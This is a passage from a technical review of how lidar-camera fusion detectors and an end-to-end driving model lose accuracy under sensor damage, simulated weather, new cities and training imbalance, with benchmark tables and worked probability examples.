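where F₁ and F₂ are the lidar and camera features, and W₁, W₂ and b stay fixed after training. If fog fills F₁ with traces of objects that don't exist, W₁ passes them on as strongly as it passes on real ones. Later layers are nonlinear, so they could in principle learn to recognise and suppress features typical of fog. They will do so only if the training data contained enough fog to make it worthwhile.

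Wang, Caesar and colleagues made such fixed weights visible in *UniBEV*. Their detector takes a weighted average of lidar and camera features instead of concatenating them. It learns a pair of weights that add up to 1 for each of 256 feature channels. After training, the lidar weights totalled 149.9 and the camera weights 106.1, although the camera weight was much larger in some channels. The detector uses the same weights in clear weather and in snowstorms.

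Fusion by attention calculates the weights anew for each input. In a simple version, each modality receives a score, s₁ = a₁·F₁ for lidar and s₂ = a₂·F₂ for the camera, and the lidar's weight is

α₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

However, the vectors a₁ and a₂ that produce the scores are still fixed after training. A lidar weight of 0.8 corresponds to a lidar score 1.4 higher than the camera's. In the foggy example, the ideal formula requires a lidar weight of 0.1, so the lidar score must fall to 2.2 below the camera's. Training on clear days never rewards the network for making that change. The network could even learn to raise the lidar's score in fog, because fog produces dense echoes close to the car, and in the training recordings such echoes may always have come from solid objects.

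Some attention designs also fix the order in which the network uses the sensors. TransFusion, a widely used detector, first predicts objects from the lidar data and then refines them with the images. *CoreNet* (2025) criticises such methods for depending too much on the lidar branch, since they cannot produce correct results when that branch has problems. If the detector finds no candidate for an object in the lidar data, it has nothing to refine with the images.

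Ordinary tests may not reveal that a network has learned to weight its sensors badly. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026, *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*) object that engineers can't inspect learned weights before deployment to see where a detector relies on which sensor. They mapped each sensor's reliability by distance, direction and density of lidar points, and added the map to four trained detectors. In conditions like those of the training data, this improved detection by 0.1 to 1.3 mAP, with the smallest gain for the detector whose own fusion was most adaptive. The learned weights therefore seem to have been nearly adequate for familiar conditions, but this is little evidence of how well they would work in unfamiliar ones.

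### Which probabilities change

If the sensors' errors are independent once the true state y is given, Bayes' rule says how to combine the readings:

p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(y) · p(x₁ | y) · p(x₂ | y).

A well-trained network approximates the left side as it was in the training recordings. A new environment can change any factor on the right, or break the independence that lets us multiply them.

Suppose one place in ten in the recordings contains a pedestrian. The lidar detects 95% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty places, while the camera detects 80% and raises a false alarm in 5%. If the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar doesn't, the odds of a pedestrian are (1/9) × (0.05/0.99) × (0.80/0.05) = 0.09, or a probability of 8%. That is reasonable in clear weather, when the lidar rarely misses anyone. The table compares the output of a network that has learned these numbers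 with the correct answer after three changes.

| Change | Readings | Learned answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar now detects only 20% of pedestrians | Camera yes, lidar no | 8% | 59% |
| False alarms now coincide | Both yes | 99.4% | 91% |
| Pedestrians are now in 40% of places | Camera yes, lidar no | 8% | 35% |

The first row shows a one-sided shift, in which only p(x₁ | y) changes, as might happen to the lidar in fog. The factor for a missing lidar detection should rise from 0.05/0.99 to 0.80/0.99, but the network still treats the missing detection as strong evidence that the road is empty. This outweighs the evidence from the camera, which still works as well as before.

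In the second row, the camera still raises false alarms in 5% of empty places and the lidar in 1%, so testing each sensor separately would show no change. But a common cause, such as spray behind a lorry, now often triggers both, and they raise a false alarm together in 0.8% of empty places instead of 0.05%. When both sensors report a pedestrian, they are wrong about fifteen times as often as in the data the network learned from.

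The third row changes only p(y), as a move to a busier city might. The sensor factors are still correct, so anyone who knew the new p(y) could correct the network's answer by multiplying the odds by six. In a real move, the vehicles and buildings usually look different too, which changes p(x₂ | y) and often p(x₁ | y).

*CCF* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how large these effects are in real recordings. It used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar, and trained a fused detector on 226 clear daytime scenes from Singapore. The detector's mAP was 68.4 in similar scenes, 41.9 in rain, 42.9 at night and 47.4 in Boston, so moving to another city lowered the score almost as much as rain did. The night figure exaggerates the loss because mAP averages over all ten classes, and the night scenes contain no buses, trailers or construction vehicles.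 If those three classes count as zero, the average over the other seven is about 61.

An improved version of the detector scored 44.7 in rain and 50.6 in Boston after the same restricted training. Trained on the full training set, it scored 72.9 and 73.6, so the sensors had recorded enough to find the objects, and most of the loss came from the training. The full set also has about three times as many scenes as the restricted one, so some of the improvement probably comes from the amount of data rather than its variety.

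### How joint training neglects the weaker modality

A network that combines several inputs could ignore an unhelpful one by setting the weights on that input to zero. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, showed that training often fails to find this solution. They trained networks to recognise 400 kinds of human action in 260,000 videos. A network given only the images was correct on 72.6% of the test videos. Adding the sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and a computed map of motion lowered it to 70.0%.

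The joint networks did better on the training videos and worse on new ones, which means they overfitted, or learned patterns that exist only in the training set. The sound part overfitted more than the image part, so no single training schedule suited both. Gates that varied each modality's influence according to the input didn't help. Weighting each modality's training signal by its progress on new videos divided by the square of its overfitting raised accuracy to 75.8%. This rule has nearly the same form as inverse-variance weighting, with overfitting in place of sensor noise.

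Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose a more specific cause in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*. Their "greedy learner hypothesis" is that a joint network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the other. The usual loss for classification makes this plausible, because the correction it sends back through the network is proportional to the remaining error, which is one minus the probability the network gives the right answer. If the faster modality raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the slower modality receives a fiftieth of the earlier correction.

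Researchers measured how much a network neglects a modality by replacing what that modality contributes to the other modality's branch with its average over the training set. If accuracy changes from A to A′, the modality's utilisation rate is (A − A′)/A. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour, so the network hardly used the colour video. As a control, the researchers trained networks on two identical copies of one modality, and on average neither copy dominated. Networks trained on two different modalities tended to favour the same one each time.

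An experiment with handwritten digits shows how a network that combines inputs can fail in a new environment. Each digit came as a grey image and a coloured one. The colour nearly determined the digit in the training set but was almost useless for identifying it in the test set. A network that received only the grey images was right 99% of the time, but a joint network that received both was right only 45% of the time. On tasks where no such clue became unreliable, joint networks did slightly better than the best single-modality ones, with 79.8% against 77.6% for gestures. A network's underuse of one modality can therefore go unnoticed until conditions change.

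These general results come from classifying videos and images, but a driving detector must also place objects in three dimensions, which gives lidar a particular advantage during training. In the detector that Wu, Wang and colleagues examined, the camera and lidar branches each propose candidate objects, and the training procedure pairs each labeled object with the candidate that fits it best. A branch learns little about where objects are from its unpaired candidates. On average, each training sample had 9.375 paired lidar candidates and 0.25 paired camera candidates, a ratio of 37.5 to 1.

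The camera candidates lose this competition because they have to estimate distance from the image. Even in familiar conditions, the matched candidates were off by an average of 1.78 m, and in rain by 3.01 m. The unmatched ones receive so little training that they have little chance to improve. On their own, the camera candidates scored 18.4 mAP and the lidar candidates 67.8. In the 2D image, however, the camera branch located objects better than the lidar branch in all four conditions. It found the objects but placed them at the wrong distance, and the fused detector made little use of them.

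Giving the camera branch a separate training signal raised the score by 0.9 in rain and 0.7 in Boston but lowered it by 0.8 at night, when the images are worst. If neglect of the camera were the only problem, the extra training should have helped everywhere. These differences are small and may be partly noise, but they suggest that a fixed shift of influence towards the camera replaces one weakness with another.

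Other driving papers describe the same imbalance. According to *Fusion4CA* (2026), many BEV fusion methods do only slightly better than lidar alone because they rely too much on lidar. *Efficient Multimodal 3D Object Detector via Instance-Level Contrastive Distillation* (2025) reports that two-branch detectors sometimes do worse than lidar-only ones, partly because the branches learn at different speeds.

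### Taking a sensor away

Removing one sensor is the most direct way to see what a fused detector depends on. Wang, Caesar and colleagues did this with UniBEV and two earlier designs, BEVFusion, which concatenates the features, and MetaBEV, which merges them by attention. They had trained all three with one modality removed in half of the steps, choosing lidar and camera equally often. The table shows mAP on nuScenes, along with the scores of UniBEV's two branches when trained separately.

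| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 58.7 | 49.1 | 22.6 |
| MetaBEV | 62.5 | 57.8 | 25.9 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| UniBEV's branches, trained separately | – | 57.8 | 36.9 |

Without lidar, UniBEV scores only 2 points less than a camera branch trained without lidar, so it makes nearly full use of the images when they are its only input. Although it loses 29 points without lidar and only 6 without cameras, that difference alone therefore doesn't prove that it relies too much on lidar.

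The researchers then varied which sensor was removed during training. In one version, they only ever removed the cameras, so the detector was never trained on images alone, and it scored 3.0 when tested that way. In the reverse case, a detector that was never trained on lidar alone still scored 45.5 on it. Both detectors received images and lidar together in the other half of their training. That joint training gave the lidar branch most of what it needed to work by itself, but it gave the camera branch almost nothing that worked without lidar. The images contained enough information for a much higher score, since the separately trained camera branch scored 36.9 with them. The jointly trained camera branch may also have produced useful features that the detector's final layers never learned to interpret without lidar features alongside.

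### Learned reliance or lost information?

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, trained seven detectors on intact nuScenes data and tested them on artificially damaged data. They conclude that damage to lidar reduces accuracy much more than damage to cameras. The largest losses support this, with BEVFusion's mAP falling from 68.5 to 22.0 when the lidar covered only 120° instead of 360°, and to 11.3 when it had one beam instead of 32. Losing one of the six cameras lowered it only to 64.1. But losing one camera is a less severe cut, because the other five still cover most of the surroundings.

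The difference between lidar damage and image damage is much smaller for simulated weather, blur and similar disturbances. Averaged over the six kinds of heavy disturbance applied to each sensor, BEVFusion scored 63.0 with damaged lidar data and 64.1 with damaged images. Another detector, FUTR3D, did worse with damaged images (55.4) than with damaged lidar data (60.7). The finding that lidar damage lowers scores far more than image damage therefore holds for missing beams and a narrower field of view, but not for every disturbance or detector.

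Degrading the data from both sensors at once lowers performance by more than the two separate losses combined, because neither sensor can make up for the other. BEVFusion's score fell by 5.2 points with heavy fog in the lidar data alone, 2.6 with fog in the images alone, and 9.6 with fog in both. Snow and motion blur show the same pattern.

A simpler explanation for the dependence on lidar is that it measures distance directly, so even an ideal combination would rely on it heavily and suffer when it fails. Cao and colleagues offer some support for this. They ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes. Of the 187,544 labeled objects, 22.4% were found only by the lidar detector, 8.6% only by the camera detector, 37.8% by both, and the rest by neither.

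The lidar's advantage depended on the object, though. Only the lidar detector found 24.2% of trucks, and only the camera detector found 2.9%. For traffic cones, the figures were 14.3% and 16.8%. Favoring lidar is therefore right on average but wrong for cones. The analysis covered only geometry, not weather or light.

To separate learned reliance from lost information, one can compare three detectors on the same damaged data. One has trained on intact data, another of the same design has trained on the damage, and the last uses only the intact sensor. If the first does much worse than the other two, the data still contain the information and the detector misuses it. Ding and colleagues report scores that allow part of this comparison, for a lidar with a narrower field of view:

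| Lidar coverage | MetaBEV, trained on full circle | MetaBEV, trained on the cut | TransFusion, trained on full circle | TransFusion, trained on the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360° | 68.6 | – | 67.3 | – |
| 180° | 31.9 | 47.8 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| 120° | 23.3 | 42.7 | 21.2 | 20.3 |

Training on the cut recovered 43% of MetaBEV's loss in both cases, so at least that part of the loss came from what the network had learned and not from missing data. The rest could be lost information or a limit of the design. TransFusion recovered nothing, probably because it detects objects in the lidar data first and training can't change that order. The comparison is rough, since the retrained TransFusion scores come from another paper.

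All six cameras still worked in these tests, yet MetaBEV scored 23.3, less than half the 55.0 that StreamPETR, the camera-only detector Cao and colleagues used, scores on the same dataset. StreamPETR is a different design that also draws on earlier frames, so MetaBEV might not reach 55 from images, but even UniBEV's simpler camera branch scores 36.9. Lidar carries more information about position, which explains why networks come to rely on it, but losing that information can't explain a score this far below what cameras achieve alone.

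A stricter test would remove the lidar's advantage before training. Researchers could thin out the lidar data until lidar-only and camera-only detectors scored the same, then train a joint detector on the thinned lidar data and the camera images. If it still underused the cameras, the cause would be a difference in how quickly it learns from each sensor, because neither sensor would be more informative overall.

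### When the sensors themselves are different

The cuts to beams and field of view also represent what happens when a manufacturer puts a trained network into a car with different hardware. Suppose a lidar's beams are 1.33° apart. At a distance of 40 m, the gap between them is 0.93 m, so one or two beams hit a car 1.5 m tall. With half as many beams, the gap is 1.86 m, and the car can fall between two beams. A network that has learned how many points a car produces at each distance then receives a pattern that came from smaller or more distant objects during training.

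BEVFusion's scores suggest that the unfamiliar pattern itself hurts performance. Its score fell by 11.6 points when the lidar went from 32 beams to 16, but by only 1.1 when it went from 16 to 8. If the missing lidar points were the only cause, one would expect the second halving to hurt at least as much as the first. All seven detectors had this steep first drop, although the way the researchers removed the beams could partly explain it.

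Moving a camera causes a different error. If the new position has been measured, software can correct for it when projecting image features onto the map, but the network may still misjudge distance. On a flat road, the point where a car's tyres touch the ground at distance d appears at an angle of about h/d below the horizon for a camera at height h. A network trained with cameras 1.5 m above the road implicitly uses that height to estimate distance. If the camera sits at 1.2 m in a lower car, the tyres of a car 30 m ahead appear at an angle of 0.04 radians, and the network infers a distance of 1.5/0.04, or 37.5 m. The lidar still measures 30 m, so the camera and lidar features for the same car end up in different places on the map.

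A camera's lens can also affect how much a network learns to rely on it. Cao and colleagues report that the lidar detector found 20 percentage points more of the objects behind the car than the camera detector did, but only 7 points more of those in front. They suspect this is because the rear camera has a wider lens, which spreads its pixels over a larger area. A network can learn to rely less on that car's rear camera, but it would then rely too little on a better rear camera in another car.

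Some of what a network learns about its sensors carries over to different hardware. Cao and colleagues trained a program on nuScenes to predict, from an object's distance, size and other properties, which of the two detectors would find it. On two datasets recorded with other lidars and cameras, the program without retraining kept 90 to 91% of the score it reached when retrained on each. A manufacturer also can't know in advance what weather each car will meet, but it knows about a change of sensors before it sells the car and can record new training data with them.

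## How much accuracy is lost in tests?

Most measurements of these losses come from corruption benchmarks, test sets that researchers make by adding simulated weather, noise or sensor faults to ordinary recordings. They then compare a trained detector's scores on the altered and original recordings. The streets, vehicles and human labels are the same in both, so any drop comes from the alteration, but the simulation software limits how realistic the altered recordings are.

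### Damage to one sensor

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 detectors on three public datasets (KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo) with software-generated corruptions. The 27 corruptions cover weather, sensor faults, motion, unusual objects and misalignment between sensors, each at five levels of severity. The table shows mAP on nuScenes for a lidar-only detector, a camera-only detector and a fused one, averaged over the five severities. A dash means that the corruption doesn't apply to that detector.

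| Change | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Rain | 56.1 | 25.0 | 66.1 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 |
| Lidar covers only part of the circle | 20.8 | – | 27.2 |
| Errors in the car's estimate of its own motion | 11.0 | – | 27.6 |
| Data from one sensor delayed | – | – | 49.0 |
| Average over all corruptions tested | 49.8 | 22.8 | 61.0 |

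The fused detector does better than the other two in all three kinds of weather. But when the lidar loses part of its field of view, BEVFusion scores 27.2 even though its six cameras are intact, while BEVFormer scores 41.7 with cameras alone. BEVFusion also scores lower than BEVFormer when errors in the car's estimated motion distort the point cloud. BEVFormer is a different design, but its score shows that the images contained enough information for a much better result.

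In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023) focused on faults they had seen in working vehicles. They restricted the lidar's field of view or removed its data entirely, froze the data from one sensor, dropped cameras, and turned cameras slightly on their mounts. To simulate dirty lenses, they photographed mud sprayed on transparent film and pasted the spots onto the images. On nuScenes, the BEVFusion model they tested scored 67.9 with intact data, 65.5 with cameras missing, 65.3 with mud on the lenses and 21.1 with a restricted lidar view. That last score was lower than the 34.9 that DETR3D, a camera-only detector, scored on intact images. On Waymo data, however, DETR3D scored only 16.2, while the fused detector TransFusion scored 30.2 even with the restricted lidar view. Whether fusion does worse than one sensor therefore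 also depends on how good the single-sensor detector is.

One test measures how much cameras help a fused detector when the lidar misses an object. On rainy days, a black car can return almost no lidar points while a white car beside it returns plenty. To imitate this, the test deletes the lidar points on each object with a probability of one half. CenterPoint's score fell from 56.8 to 28.4, exactly half, as expected for a detector that can't find an object without lidar points. The fused detectors still had intact images of every affected object, but TransFusion fell from 66.9 to 34.6 and BEVFusion from 67.9 to 39.2. If they would have lost half their scores without help from the images, the images recovered about 3% of that loss for TransFusion and 15% for BEVFusion.

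Cameras help much more when the lidar data are sparse everywhere. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* by randomly deleting lidar points from the nuScenes validation set and running the trained detector on the remaining data.

| Lidar points deleted | Lidar only (mAP) | Lidar and intact cameras (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
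| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

With 90% of the points gone, the fused detector scored 50.1, well above the 34.1 from the thinned lidar data alone and the 35.6 from the cameras alone, as fusion should. Restricting the lidar to 120°, as described earlier, removes only two-thirds of the circle, yet BEVFusion fell to 22.0 under that restriction in the tests by Ding and colleagues. Random deletion leaves a few points on most nearby objects, which is apparently enough for the network to anchor its image features, while a missing sector leaves no points on the objects inside it. The distribution of the missing points therefore matters more than their number.

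Kumar and colleagues also covered parts of the images with blurred patches, using dirt patterns recorded on real lenses. Without lidar, this lowered the score from 35.6 to 20.9. With intact lidar, the fused score fell only from 68.5 to 65.7. They conclude that the detector relies more on lidar, which agrees with the training imbalance described earlier, but they compare moderately dirty cameras with a lidar missing 90% of its points. Deleting 30% of the points lowers the fused score by 1.3 points, less than the 2.8 it loses to dirty lenses.

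### Damage to both sensors

Dense fog weakens both cameras and lidar, and it produces the clearest benchmark cases of fusion reducing accuracy. On the KITTI dataset, Dong and colleagues compared six lidar-only detectors with two fused ones, EPNet and Focals Conv. The table shows average precision for cars. PV-RCNN was the most accurate lidar-only detector.

| Change | PV-RCNN (lidar) | EPNet (both) | Focals Conv (both) |
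|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| Fog | 79.5 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| Rain | 51.6 | 36.3 | 41.3 |
| Snow | 52.4 | 34.6 | 34.8 |
| Noise in the lidar data only | 65.1 | 60.9 | 82.1 |

In clear conditions, Focals Conv scored slightly higher than PV-RCNN. In fog it scored 35 points lower, even though it also receives the lidar data. Four of the other five lidar-only detectors beat both fused detectors, Focals Conv and EPNet, by almost 20 points or more in fog. The exception, 3DSSD, scored 45.9. The researchers explain that intact images help a fused detector cope with lidar noise, but that when both inputs are damaged, each one reduces its accuracy. The last row supports the first claim for Focals Conv but not for EPNet, which did worse than PV-RCNN despite having the same intact images.

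One weakness of the fog result is that the simulated fog may not have been equally dense in the images and the lidar data. The image fog came from a standard image-editing library with preset strengths, while the lidar fog came from the physical model of Hahner and colleagues. In the same test, the camera-only detector PGD lost nearly nine-tenths of its already low score, which suggests that the image fog was much thicker. Real fog that affected the lidar this little would probably affect the images less than the simulated fog did.

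*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors that combine camera and lidar data. It applied ten corruptions to nuScenes at three severities each, using the lidar fog settings to generate matching fog in the images. It measured how much of its clean score each detector kept, using the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with the accuracy of each object's position, size, orientation and speed. In fog with visibility between 300 and 50 m, CMT kept 81% of its score, SparseFusion 77%, TransFusion and BEVFusion 75%, and DeepInteraction only 58%. Averaged over all ten corruptions, the range was much narrower, from 80% for DeepInteraction to 87% for CMT. DeepInteraction and BEVFusion have the same clear-weather mAP of 68.7, so comparing those scores would not have revealed their difference in fog.

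Corruptions with the same name can differ a lot between benchmarks. Measured by the same detection score, BEVFusion keeps 96% of its performance in the snow simulated by Dong and colleagues but 77% in that of *MultiCorrupt*. Dong and colleagues simulate up to about 7 mm of snowfall an hour, while *MultiCorrupt* simulates up to 70 mm. The results for misalignment also differ. BEVFusion loses less than one point of mAP when Yu and colleagues rotate the cameras by 1 to 5°, but it loses 30% of its detection score in *MultiCorrupt* with rotations of 1 to 3° in only some of the frames. This is probably because Yu and colleagues change only the camera calibration, while *MultiCorrupt* lists its misalignment as a change to both sensors. Rotating the point cloud by 3° moves an object 40 m away by 2 m, so the detector would place its boxes away from the labels even if it ignored the images.

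These detectors date from 2022 and 2023, but newer papers still use them as the standard of comparison. One is the 2026 study by Ding and colleagues, whose figures for damaged lidar agree with the older ones. This agreement shows that the results are repeatable, but we can't infer from it how the unpublished networks in current cars would perform.

### Recorded rain, night and fog

nuScenes labels each scene as dry or rainy and as day or night, so researchers can also measure losses in weather that nobody simulated. The table gives the scores of three of the detectors that Dong and colleagues tested.

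| Detector | Dry | Rainy | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 56.0 | 54.2 | 56.7 | 31.0 |
| BEVFormer (cameras) | 41.0 | 44.0 | 41.9 | 21.2 |
| BEVFusion (both) | 67.2 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 39.5 |

Rain barely lowers the accuracy of the detectors in the table, and the two with cameras even score higher in it. Yet the detector that Wu, Wang and colleagues trained only on clear Singapore days lost 26 points in rain from the same dataset. The training data are the most likely explanation, because the detectors in the table were trained on rainy scenes as well. Real rain, at least in the amounts that nuScenes contains, is hard mainly for networks that were not trained on it.

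The night scores are harder to interpret, because the raw figures make darkness look much more harmful than it is. The lidar-only detector loses almost half its score at night, but darkness can't be the cause, since lidar works as well in the dark as by day. The night scenes lack three of the ten classes of object. Assuming that those classes count as zero, averaging over the other seven raises the night scores to about 44 for CenterPoint, 30 for BEVFormer and 56 for BEVFusion. Each detector then loses 11 or 12 points compared with daytime. The correction is rough, because the daytime scores still include all ten classes, but it suggests that much of the remaining loss comes from other differences between the scenes, such as fewer or more distant objects.

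In real recordings of dense fog, the clear-weather lidar detector that Hahner and colleagues tested lost 40% of its score for cars. Such recordings are scarce. Kumar and colleagues simulated the damage because, they say, nuScenes has too little severe fog, heavy rain or lens dirt for a controlled study. A few datasets were recorded in bad weather, including the one from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), a project on fusing several sensors in weather absent from the training data. Beemelmanns and colleagues object that such datasets contain a limited range of scenes and differ strongly from ordinary datasets. If a detector trained on nuScenes were tested on one of them, its score would reflect the new sensors and streets as well as the fog.

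### New cities and other vehicle sizes

Moving to a new city can reduce a detector's accuracy more than most simulated corruptions do. A detector that Wu, Wang and colleagues trained in Singapore lost 21 points of mAP in Boston, while BEVFusion loses an average of 7.4 points over the corruptions in Dong and colleagues' nuScenes test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Singapore detector was trained on far fewer scenes. None of the corruption benchmarks simulates a change of city.

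Dong and colleagues simulated one part of such a move, a change in vehicle size, by stretching or shrinking objects by 4 to 20% in both the point clouds and the images. On nuScenes, BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 64.6, CenterPoint's from 59.3 to 51.1, and that of the camera-only BEVFormer from 41.7 to 17.6. Unfamiliar sizes cause errors in distance estimates from camera images, but the lidar data largely protect the fused detector from these errors.

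The same change lowers scores more on KITTI, where Focals Conv fell from 85.9 to 69.5. The scoring rules explain part of this. nuScenes accepts a detection if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, whatever the size of the box. For cars, KITTI requires the predicted and true boxes to share at least 70% of their combined volume. Suppose a car is 20% larger than usual in all three dimensions, and the detector draws a perfectly centred box of the usual size. The overlap is 1/1.2³, or 58%, so KITTI counts the car as missed, although the box locates it to within half a metre. For a car 10% larger, the overlap is 75% and the detection counts. A detector's measured loss of accuracy abroad therefore depends partly on whether the test measures an object's position or its exact outline.

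### Errors in the planned path

Some newer systems use an end-to-end model, which takes in sensor data and outputs the path the car should follow, not just a list of objects. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj of the chip maker NVIDIA tested one called Alpamayo R1. This vision-language-action model has 10 billion parameters and produces a written explanation along with its path. It uses several cameras and the car's recent motion but no lidar or radar, so the test can show how bad images affect planning but not whether another sensor would have made up for them.

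The researchers ran the model on 1,996 recorded drives and applied eight changes to the images of all cameras. For each drive, the model predicted the car's position at 64 moments over the next 6.4 seconds. The average displacement error is the mean distance between these positions and where the car really went:

ADE = (1/64) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖,

where p̂ₜ is the predicted position at moment t and pₜ the real one. The last column of the table shows how often the model's path differed from its own path on intact images by more than a threshold of 5 m, a figure that needs some explanation.

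| Change to the images | Mean error (ADE) | Paths that changed by more than the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.8% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 48.5% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 70.6% |
| Darkened to 40% | 2.06 m | 51.7% |
| Brightened to 160% | 2.06 m | 34.7% |
| Light fog (about 500 m visibility) | 2.06 m | 18.1% |
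| Dense fog (about 100 m visibility) | 2.09 m | 47.3% |

The mean error rises only slightly, by 9 cm in dense fog and 30 cm under the worst noise. By comparison, a simple forecast that the car will continue straight ahead at its current speed is off by 6.32 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj warn that the dangerous cases don't show up in the mean. They point to the 70.6% of drives in the last column for the heaviest noise, and call a 5 m deviation "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds".

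The 5 m threshold applies to the square root of the summed squared distances between the two paths at all 64 moments, not to a distance on the road. If the new path stays a constant distance d from the old one, the formula gives √64 × d, or 8d, so the threshold corresponds to a gap of only 63 cm. If the paths start together and drift apart steadily, it corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 m after 6.4 seconds. Part of the gap may also be along the road rather than sideways, because the car brakes slightly earlier or later. The column shows that noise often changes the planned path noticeably, but it doesn't measure how often the car would leave its lane.

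The researchers' follow-up, *When and How Severely* (2026), breaks the same data down by driving situation and measures how much noise it takes to raise the model's error in each by more than 15%. When the car is stopping at signals, the error stays within that limit even at the highest noise level, but when it is following another vehicle, the error stays within the limit only up to σ = 50. *Lost in Fog* had named both as the most vulnerable situations, with errors rising by up to 0.36 m at signals and 0.34 m behind another vehicle. The two papers can disagree because a percentage limit allows a larger increase in metres where the model is already less accurate. On intact images, the error is 2.47 m at signals, which allows an increase of 0.37 m, and 1.75 m behind another vehicle, which allows only 0.26 m. The result for signals is also statistically weak, since it held in only 56% of the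 repeated random samples the researchers drew from their drives.

The model planned once from each damaged recording, and these errors did not affect where the recorded car went. In a real car, a small error changes where the next images are taken from, so the error can grow or correct itself. The noise was also artificial and unrelated from one frame to the next, whereas mud on a lens stays in the same place.

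### Does simulated weather predict real losses?

Dong and colleagues think that tests in simulated conditions, on the whole, reflect performance in real ones. They compared their simulated rain with the rainy scenes in nuScenes and found that detectors using lidar scored similarly in both. BEVFusion scores 66.1 in simulated rain and 68.7 in real rain, while CenterPoint scores 56.1 and 54.2. The detectors also rank in nearly the same order. For camera images, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reports that models which improved on simulated corruptions also became more robust to real rain, snow and fog. If that holds generally, engineers can use simulated damage to choose between detectors even if the simulation misestimates the loss in accuracy.

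The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems because the detectors rank almost the same way on intact data, so their scores on unaltered recordings would have predicted the order in real rain just as well. For camera-only detectors, the size of the simulated effect is also wrong. Simulated rain cuts BEVFormer's score from 41.7 to 25.0, but in real rain it scores 44.0. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of drawing realistic bad weather into images. The real rain may also have been lighter than the simulated rain.

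Simulation can also understate the loss. In simulated fog, PV-RCNN lost only 6% of its score for cars, while the detector in the real dense fog lost 40%. Much of that gap comes from fog density, since the simulated score is an average over fogs with visibility from about 600 m down to 50 m. But the simulation also relies on an assumed value for how strongly fog reflects the lidar's own light, and Shinde and colleagues calculate that this value can be off by more than a factor of ten.

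The effect of simulated weather also varies between datasets, so a loss measured on one may not hold on another. The same rain program cuts the accuracy of the lidar detector PointPillars from 78.4 to 36.2 on KITTI but leaves it unchanged at 27.7 on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on nuScenes lose less accuracy because the dataset includes bad weather. KITTI's stricter overlap rule probably adds to the difference.

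Real conditions also combine several changes, whereas Yu and colleagues deliberately simulated one fault at a time, as most tests do. Simulation is most trustworthy for simple hardware faults, because deleting a camera's images in software has the same effect as a broken cable. Benchmarks agree well on these faults. For example, BEVFusion scored between 21 and 27 in three separate studies that restricted the lidar's view. The weather scores help identify which inputs a detector depends on, but they poorly predict how much accuracy it will lose on a given road.

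### Why a lower score is not a crash rate

A score averaged over many objects can stay high while the detector fails on the ones that matter most. In simulated fog on KITTI, PV-RCNN's score for cars barely changed, at 79.5, but the score for pedestrians fell from 54.5 to 0.7 and the score for cyclists from 70.4 to 4.3. Pedestrians return fewer lidar points than cars, so the detector has fewer to spare. The size of the pedestrian drop may partly be an artifact of the simulation, since simulated rain and snow hardly affected the pedestrian score but cut the car score by a third or more.

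mAP also ignores how a car uses the detections. It depends on the order of the detector's confidence scores and not on their values. Suppose fog halves the confidence of every detection. The order doesn't change, so neither does the mAP. But if the braking software reacts only to detections with a confidence above 0.5, it now reacts to nothing. A different threshold could restore the old behaviour, which is why the same loss of mAP can be harmless in one car and serious in another.

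The benchmarks score each moment separately, but a car gets many chances to see the same pedestrian. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the pedestrian five times in a row is 0.24%. If the cause is a dark coat in fog, the misses are not independent, and the probability could be close to 30%. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the lidar detector, with 90% of the points deleted and no camera, missed an object and found it only five samples later, when the object was closer. At the dataset's two samples a second, that is a delay of 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 m.

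How often the conditions occur matters as well. If p(c) is the share of driving that takes place in condition c, and r(c) is the crash rate in that condition, the overall rate is

R = Σ p(c) · r(c).

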